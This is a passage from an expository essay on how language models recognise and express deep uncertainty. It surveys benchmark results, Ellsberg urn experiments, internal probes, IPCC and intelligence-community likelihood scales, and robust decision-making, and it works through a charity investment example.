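| Forecasts without close precedents | Will experiments confirm a fifth fundamental force by 2035? | 20 |
| Invented settings | Can the first player force a win at Vermex, a made-up board game? | 9 |
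| Open-ended dilemmas | How should a hospital choose between two patients who need its only ventilator? | 0 |
| Strategic choices | Should a firm pay to join a safety scheme if nobody knows how the regulator will react? | 2 |

Each of the 31 questions included "cannot be determined" among its options, and this was always the correct answer. Seven models answered every question five times under each of five instructions. They also answered 14 control questions about arithmetic and simple probabilities.

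| Instruction | Chose "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Reason in three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| Reason in about seven steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about fifteen steps | 64.4% |
| Reason for as long as needed | 62.1% |

On average, accuracy was 12.7 percentage points lower with reasoning than without it. The estimated drop is 17.3 points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5) in a statistical model that accounts for differences between questions and between language models. Accuracy on the control questions fell by only 1.7 points. Most of the drop came from asking for any reasoning at all, since going from three steps to fifteen lowered accuracy by only another two points.

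The drop was clear in the three Qwen2.5 models. It was likely in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with probabilities of 91% and 88% that reasoning hurt more on these questions than on the controls. The result for Mistral 7B was inconclusive, and reasoning helped Phi-3.5, the smallest model. When Bogdan let the effect of reasoning vary from question to question, the overall probability fell to 93.5%, just below the 95% threshold the study had set in advance.

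None of the seven models was a specialized reasoning model, but Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that reasoning models abstain less than ordinary ones. Both results could be explained without Bogdan's theory, since models might choose definite answers after reasoning simply because their training rewarded them for reaching one.

### Is "cannot be determined" the right answer?

A model that chose "cannot be determined" every time would have scored 100% on the 31 questions. The controls couldn't detect this, because they asked for numbers, such as the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice. A better control would offer the same options for a question with a well-founded answer, such as whether any hurricane will form in the Atlantic before 2030. If reasoning also moved models from "cannot be determined" to "yes" on that question, the drop in Bogdan's experiment might only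 mean that reasoning makes models more decisive.

Some of the benchmark's questions may also have better answers than "cannot be determined". One sample question asks whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of the continent's total trade by 2030. A forecaster who studied decades of relevant trade statistics and answered "no" would get no credit. Like an abstention, "cannot be determined" also doesn't show whether a sound probability exists.

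Another question asks whether the sequence 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4, ... is a "fnobel", an invented mathematical object defined by the inequality $a_{k+1} \le a_k(1+1/k)$. The word is unfamiliar, but a little algebra shows that the sequence satisfies the inequality at every step, so the answer appears to be yes. In a small pilot, Mistral 7B began answering "cannot be determined" when it reasoned for longer. Bogdan interpreted this as the model recognizing deep uncertainty, but it looks more like a mistake.

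The questions about invented settings seem to test whether models notice missing context. Nobody can say who wins at Vermex because the question doesn't give the full rules. AbstentionBench treats questions with missing context separately from questions whose answers nobody knows.

### What the screening removed

Models helped to choose the questions, so the 77.1% isn't an estimate of how often models recognize deep uncertainty. Bogdan tested the candidate questions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large, five times each in the final version of the screening. A question failed if at least 80% of the answers were the same definite answer. It passed if the models disagreed, or if at least 80% answered "cannot be determined".

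The reasoning behind this was that models that agree on a definite answer share a strong expectation. Sometimes they were right to agree, as with a supposedly unanswerable puzzle that they could all solve. But models can also agree because they were all trained on the same popular story. One rejected question asked which type of asset would be the first to lose more than half its value by the end of 2030. The models chose commercial real estate in 94% of their answers, which Bogdan attributes to its prominence in the financial press. If the question has no sound answer, agreeing on one is the failure that a test of recognition most needs to count.

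Suppose 100 questions have no sound answer. The models identify 60 of them as unanswerable, give conflicting definite answers to 20, and all give the same definite answer to each of the other 20. Removing that last group raises their recognition rate from 60% to 75%, although the models haven't changed.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o were both screeners and subjects, so the screening removed questions on which they had been confidently wrong. This affects the comparison between direct answers and reasoning less, because every question appeared under all five instructions. But the drop could be smaller on an unscreened set, because reasoning can't lower a model's score on a question if the model already gives a definite answer when it replies directly.

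### Choosing between Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg's urns test whether models treat known and unknown odds differently without asking them to describe their uncertainty. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two bets with matching expected values, one with a known 50% chance of winning and the other on an unknown mix. Most models chose the known odds nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. Qwen3 4B, which the researchers examined in more detail, showed a substantial preference for known odds, although its choices between sure amounts and ordinary gambles followed expected value almost exactly.

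Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve older models a set of six questions about preferences, including Ellsberg's problem. The larger and newer of these models tended to answer the set more as people do. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for only one. On questions about beliefs, however, the larger and newer models gave more correct answers and fewer human-like ones. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have taught the larger models human preferences.

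A model could also have learned its choice from training text about the puzzle. Ellsberg's urns are among the best-known examples in decision theory, and nearly every account of them explains that people prefer the known odds. The prompt also states that the odds are unknown, so the model doesn't have to recognize this itself.

A Bayesian who assigns both bets the same expected value could also use the known odds as a tie-breaker every time without losing anything. Accepting slightly worse odds to avoid the unknown urn, as many of Ellsberg's respondents did, is stronger evidence of a real preference for known odds.

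Tak and colleagues changed Qwen3's preference without telling it anything new about the bets. When they shifted its internal activations in a direction associated with sadness, it chose the known odds less often, especially when the prize was large. So how often a model avoids unknown odds depends on more than what it has recognized about them.

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) gave similar urn gambles to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to measure how closely their choices followed expected utility. The method assumes that a model has a single probability for each outcome, so it can't detect this preference, which no single probability would explain. In *From Insurance to Urns*, Helzner warns readers not to confuse this kind of study with those that test for the preference.

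A more convincing test would disguise the puzzle by leaving out any mention of urns or unknown odds. For example, a traveller could choose between a bus that was on time on 490 of the last 1,000 mornings and one on a new line with no records and no reason to think it more likely to be late than on time. A model that still chose the first bus would at least have recognized without prompting that only one bus had a record.

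### Signals inside the model

A model might also represent different kinds of uncertainty internally without expressing them. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of this in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. To identify which of a small model's uncertain predictions would improve with more knowledge, they compared them with a much larger model's predictions. The small model is probably missing some knowledge if it is unsure of the next word but the large one is confident, whereas the word may be impossible to predict if both are unsure.

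A small language model may be uncertain how to continue both "The treaty dates from the year..." and "She rolled the die and got a...", but a larger model is more likely to get the year right. Researchers trained simple probes on the small model's internal activations to predict when the larger model would be more confident. The probes were accurate and worked on kinds of text they hadn't been trained on. The small model's activations therefore contained some information about whether its uncertainty came from missing knowledge.

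However, the larger model is a poor standard for deep uncertainty. It can't predict whether a town on Mars will declare independence either, so this method would group that question with the die. The method could also miss the rerouted bus if both models confidently repeat last year's frequency.

Liu and colleagues later trained probes on mathematics problems they knew to be unsolvable, so the probes didn't depend on what a larger model knew. A probe for failed reference classes could be trained similarly, on pairs of prompts with and without news that makes the old records irrelevant. No one appears to have published such a probe.

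### The missing test

None of these studies tests whether a model widens its range before a real break and keeps it narrow when no break is coming. An experimenter could start with 200 bus routes, each with a year of records and a notice about tomorrow. Half the notices would announce a change that affects punctuality, such as a new route, and the other half would announce a harmless one, such as a new colour for the buses. Before any bus runs, the model would give the lowest and highest probabilities of an on-time arrival that it considers reasonable. Here are three invented models.

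| Model | Average width before a real change | Average width before a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points | 10 points |
| B | 70 points | 70 points |
| C | 60 points | 15 points |

Model A's answers don't reflect the notices, and model B's are vague in every case. Only model C distinguishes records that still apply from those that don't. Its ranges should also narrow again once the buses have run on the new route for a few weeks.

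This comparison doesn't require a score for each range, so it avoids the problem that Seidenfeld and colleagues identified with paying forecasters for honest ranges. The problem would return if developers trained a model to do well on the test, because the model could learn which notices should get a wide range without learning anything about the evidence.

Invented notices may be too easy, so the test should also use real events from after the model's training ended. Some real breaks come without warning. If 30 of 100 series are about to break and nothing distinguishes them from the other 70, a sensible forecaster will give all 100 similar ranges, and that shouldn't count as a failure.

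The experimenter also has to avoid picking only the announcements that turned out to matter, since a model that treated every announcement as a break would look perfect. A fairer sample would include every announcement of one kind, such as all timetable changes in a region during one year. The experimenter would collect the model's ranges and then sort the announcements by whether punctuality had changed.

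## What an honest statement of deep uncertainty would contain

Even if a model widened its range at the right times, users would still need an explanation of what the range meant. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have faced this problem for decades, and both now try to report how likely something is separately from how good the evidence is.

### Two scales for climate findings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its authors one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues explain how to use them in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

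The likelihood scale turns probabilities into words, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). "Likely" means at least 66%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects how much good, consistent evidence there is and how far experts agree about it. Authors should not treat a confidence level as a probability.

The middle term on the likelihood scale, "about as likely as not", covers 33% to 66%. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use it to express a lack of knowledge. It suits a fair coin, but for the question about a Martian town's independence, an author would report "limited evidence, low agreement" and give neither a probability nor a confidence level.

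Between these extremes, the guidance matches the precision of a statement to what the authors know. The bus examples here are invented.

| What the authors know | What they report | Example for a new bus route |
|---|---|---|
| Little about the process | The state of the evidence, and which factors matter | Punctuality will depend on roadworks that nobody has measured |
| The direction of a change | Confidence, if possible | Delays will get longer |
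| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible | Delays will be minutes, not hours |
| A range | The likelihood of the range, if possible, or else confidence | Delays will be 5 to 20 minutes |
| A probability | Likelihood | There is an 80% chance of a delay over 5 minutes |
| A full distribution | The distribution | Every length of delay has its own probability |

This lets someone who has read that the new route is longer predict longer delays without making up a figure.

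IPCC authors don't always follow the guidance. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2018 survey in which over 200 of them answered most of the questions about confidence. The guidance calls for no confidence level when a finding has little evidence and little agreement, but when asked about such a finding, only 12% chose the option of not giving one. This suggests that experts too will use a scale that doesn't apply, though a survey that mostly asks for ratings may encourage people to give them.

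The authors also mixed the two scales. Kause and colleagues asked what range of probabilities "likely" and "very unlikely" stood for when the statement came with high or medium confidence. Medium confidence made the ranges about 3 percentage points wider on average and moved both ends toward 50%. "Likely" officially means 66–100% at either confidence level, but half of the ranges given for it fell inside those limits when confidence was high and only 18% when it was medium.

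According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, researchers asked 10,000 people in 24 countries what the IPCC's phrases for probability meant, and 27% interpreted them as the IPCC intended. This rose to 40% when the researchers added numbers to the phrases. Fordham Now, a university news site, reports that adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. In a paper for the IPCC (2016), the psychologist David Budescu proposed printing a range beside each phrase and letting authors narrow it where the data allow, as in "likely (65%–75%)".

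### The rules for intelligence analysts

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, sets similar rules for US intelligence agencies. Analysts choose from seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). "Roughly even chance" covers only 45–55%. Analysts may also state their confidence in the basis for a judgment, but never in the same sentence as its likelihood, because readers confuse the two.

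Several other rules in ICD 203 would help when a reference class fails. Analysts should explain where their uncertainty comes from, including how current their information is. They should state the assumptions a judgment depends on and what follows if those are wrong. They should also name indicators, meaning observations that would change the judgment. But ICD 203 has no equivalent of the first row in the IPCC's scheme, where an author describes the evidence without giving a probability.

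The rules have not ended the confusion. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written around 2019, reported that agencies agreed on three levels of confidence but not on what those levels measured. All emphasized the quality of the sources, and some also considered the difficulty of the question or the number of assumptions. Most reports seemed to default to "moderate" confidence.

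The paper gives an example that makes no sense, in which analysts say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but that they have "low confidence" in this. If their evidence is that poor, they can hardly rule out probabilities well below 95%. A range such as 40% to 97% would express both the estimate and its weakness, as long as they also explained why it was so wide.

In 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried something close to this, using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the sources. It later dropped the experiment.

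### What readers do with stated uncertainty

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) describes five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about topics such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of the drop came from uncertainty expressed in words, so a numerical range seems the safer choice for people who publish figures, who often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust.

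These experiments were about facts that someone could in principle measure, such as the number of migrants. Readers may react differently when they learn that nobody has a good basis for a probability.

In "I'm Not Sure, But..." (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with its answers less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. The study supports having language models express doubt when an answer may be wrong, though all of its questions had known answers.

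*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites work by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people overestimate how accurate language models are, and that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer without making it more accurate. An honest answer about deep uncertainty is likely to be longer than a bare number, so it could make readers more confident when it is meant to make them less so.

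### The words that models use

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of ten older models understood most probability words roughly as people do. But the models' own beliefs affected their readings much more than people's beliefs affected theirs. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two similar passages about scientists who thought something "probable". The headline about human-caused climate change announced what scientists "conclude", whereas the one linking vaccines to autism mentioned only a "possible" link. ChatGPT was right about the science, but a model that changes other people's stated uncertainty to fit its own beliefs could also remove a warning when those beliefs are outdated.

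Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on eleven words and phrases expressing probability. The models ranked them in the same order as people did, but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The biggest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. If a model uses "possible" to mean 51%, readers will tend to take it as a lower probability.

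That conclusion depends on models choosing words the same way they interpret them. To check this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four small models did worse than they would have by always answering 50.

Even a perfectly consistent vocabulary would only translate single probabilities into words. Some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, but it can also mean only that nobody can rule something out. A user who reads that it is "possible" for a Martian town to declare independence can't tell whether the model has estimated a probability or has no basis for one.

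In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the confidence a model expresses in words predicts whether its answers are right. They assigned each phrase the probability that people associate with it. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o worded its right answers more confidently than its wrong ones only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The researchers then adjusted the value of each phrase to fit how often the answers were right. On a set of science questions, this gave GPT-4o's "very likely" a value of 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people. The values run from exactly 0 for "likely" to exactly 1 for "absolutely certain", and several phrases share the same value, so they look more like a rough ranking than probabilities. The 0.355 doesn't mean that 35.5% of those answers were right. GPT-4o is also an old model. The mathematics result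 is better evidence that people can misjudge a model by taking its words at face value.

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, show that wording also depends on the social setting. They gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions but different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect facing an interrogator. The models' calibration and their use of words and numbers changed with the role.

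Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should express uncertainty more as people do. A model should use its phrases consistently, adapt to the user, explain why it is uncertain, and choose words or numbers to suit the situation. They warn that a number can look more precise than the evidence justifies, and note that a vague word can show that the probability itself is vague. They are right about single numbers, but readers interpret a word like "possible" in different ways. A numerical range also shows that the probability is vague, and the width of the range tells readers how vague it is.

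Training may discourage honest statements of deep uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that reward models, which score answers during training, have penalized hedged statements. This penalty would add to the pressure from benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

### What developers ask of their models

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty when it could affect what the user does, and to explain the source of that uncertainty. It usually wants them to give percentages only when the user requests them. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

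This ranking works for questions with known answers. It is harder to apply to a forecast of 30%, because no single outcome can prove that forecast wrong.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude calls for calibrated uncertainty and for admitting a lack of knowledge. It also treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty. Calibrated answers of 50% would not distinguish the coin from the Martian town, but admitting ignorance about the town would.

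### Choosing a plan without a probability

Users usually want a probability because they have to decide something. Lempert, Popper and Bankes describe how to make some decisions without one in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), which Mastrandrea and colleagues cite on how to support robust decisions. Their approach belongs to a field called decision-making under deep uncertainty. In outline, it works like this:

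1. List the available plans and the assumptions that nobody is sure about.
2. Calculate how each plan turns out under many combinations of those assumptions, usually by computer simulation.
3. Look for a plan that does acceptably well in nearly all of them.
4. Find the combinations in which that plan still fails, and change the plan to deal with them.

Suppose a charity has $1 million to invest for two years and will need at least that much at the end to pay its staff. A savings account pays 6% over the two years. A new kind of note, which the issuer repays by leasing out batteries for delivery vans, pays 12% but becomes worthless if it fails.

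| Plan | Final amount if the notes survive | Final amount if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Put everything in savings | $1,060,000 | $1,060,000 |
| Put $50,000 in notes and the rest in savings | $1,063,000 | $1,007,000 |
| Put everything in notes | $1,120,000 | $0 |

The plans that use savings leave the charity with enough money in both cases. Lempert and colleagues also compare plans by regret, how far a plan falls short of the best plan for the situation that occurs. The largest possible regret is $60,000 for savings alone, $57,000 for the small stake in notes and $1,060,000 for notes alone.

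With the small stake, the charity would end up with less than $1 million if the notes failed and the savings account paid less than about 5.3%. It should therefore lock in the savings rate before buying any notes.

None of these steps required knowing the probability that the notes would fail. But the charity still had to think of a fall in the savings rate, which the table would not have shown.

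### A worked answer

Suppose the charity's treasurer asks a language model how likely the battery notes are to fail within two years. The answers and records that follow are invented.

A model could answer "30%". The treasurer would have no way of knowing whether this came from hundreds of similar notes or from nothing at all. It could also answer, "This is hard to predict, and all investments carry risk." That is equally true of a government bond, so it tells the treasurer nothing about these notes. A better answer might be:

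> Nobody has a two-year record for these notes, because the first ones were sold last year. The largest comparable group is 200 notes backed by leased trucks, of which 6 (3%) failed within two years. That rate may be too low for these notes, because used trucks are easy to sell and nobody knows what used batteries will fetch. Notes backed by solar panels had the same problem when they were new, and 4 of the first 10 failed. I would consider anything from 3% to 40% reasonable, and I can't rule out a higher figure. The first big auction of used batteries is in March. The trucks are the better comparison if prices are close to what the issuers assumed, and the solar panels are if prices are less than half that. You may not need a precise figure. If you must have $1 million in two years, you could put $50,000 in the notes and the rest in an account that guarantees 6%, and you would have enough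 even if the notes failed.

The answer names two reference classes and explains why each might or might not apply. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask IPCC authors for a similar account of their evidence, and ODNI requires analysts to state their assumptions. No one appears to have tested whether naming the class helps users of language models make better decisions. The best reason to name it is so that the treasurer can disagree. Someone who knows the battery trade might reject the comparison with trucks at once.

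The range has better support. In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, expressing uncertainty in numbers reduced trust only slightly, and in the IPCC research, people understood probability phrases better with numbers attached. No single ICD 203 phrase could replace this range, because it covers parts of three bands, from "almost no chance" to "unlikely".

However, the range is less reliable than it looks. With only ten solar notes, a standard 95% confidence interval for their failure rate runs from 12% to 74%, so the answer has to include the possibility that the real figure is higher than 40%.

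The March auction is the kind of indicator that ODNI asks for. Asking for such an indicator also tests whether the model has understood the problem, because a model that had learned only that new investments are risky would have trouble naming an observation that distinguishes the trucks from the solar panels.

The suggested plan comes from the table of final amounts, and it works whatever the chance of failure. This kind of advice depends on the user's goal, so a model may have to ask about it first.

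### Objections

One objection is that the model faces no penalty for hedging. It could answer "3% to 40%" to every question about a new investment, and no single outcome would prove it wrong. Hedging can also benefit the speaker. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in those who hedged held up better. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, but the drift toward "moderate" confidence suggests that this rule isn't enough.

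The details in the worked answer make empty hedging easier to catch. If battery prices collapse in March and the model's range is still 3% to 40%, it wasn't using the evidence it named. A checker can also test the warnings as a group over many questions.

Another objection is that people need a number. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* recounts how Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency in the 1970s, asked why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. Weather forecasters have a large reference class, which his analysts often lacked. Even without one, a treasurer may have to enter a single expected loss in the accounts. The model can then give a figure, perhaps 15%, along with the range and the reasons for it.

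Sometimes no plan works across the whole range. Suppose the charity doesn't need the money soon, must put all of it into notes or none, and cares only about the average return. Savings turn $100 into $106, and notes turn it into $112 unless they fail, so notes are the better choice if the chance of failure is below 5.4%, a threshold that lies inside the range. The model should explain that the decision depends on which comparison is right, and that waiting for the auction might be worth more than any estimate it could give now.

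False alarms can mislead people too. In the same example, if trucks are the right comparison, $100 in notes becomes $108.64 on average, so a treasurer who chooses savings because of the warning gives up $2.64. If solar panels are the right comparison, the notes return only $67.20, and a treasurer who buys them without a warning ends up $38.80 worse off than with savings. Savings are therefore better on average if the chance that solar panels are the right comparison is above about 6%. The treasurer only needs to know whether the chance is above that threshold.

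Unnecessary warnings can also do harm. A patient might refuse a well-tested treatment because a model wrongly warned that its record was out of date. Users who see the same warning on every answer may stop reading it, and so miss it when a bus route really has changed.
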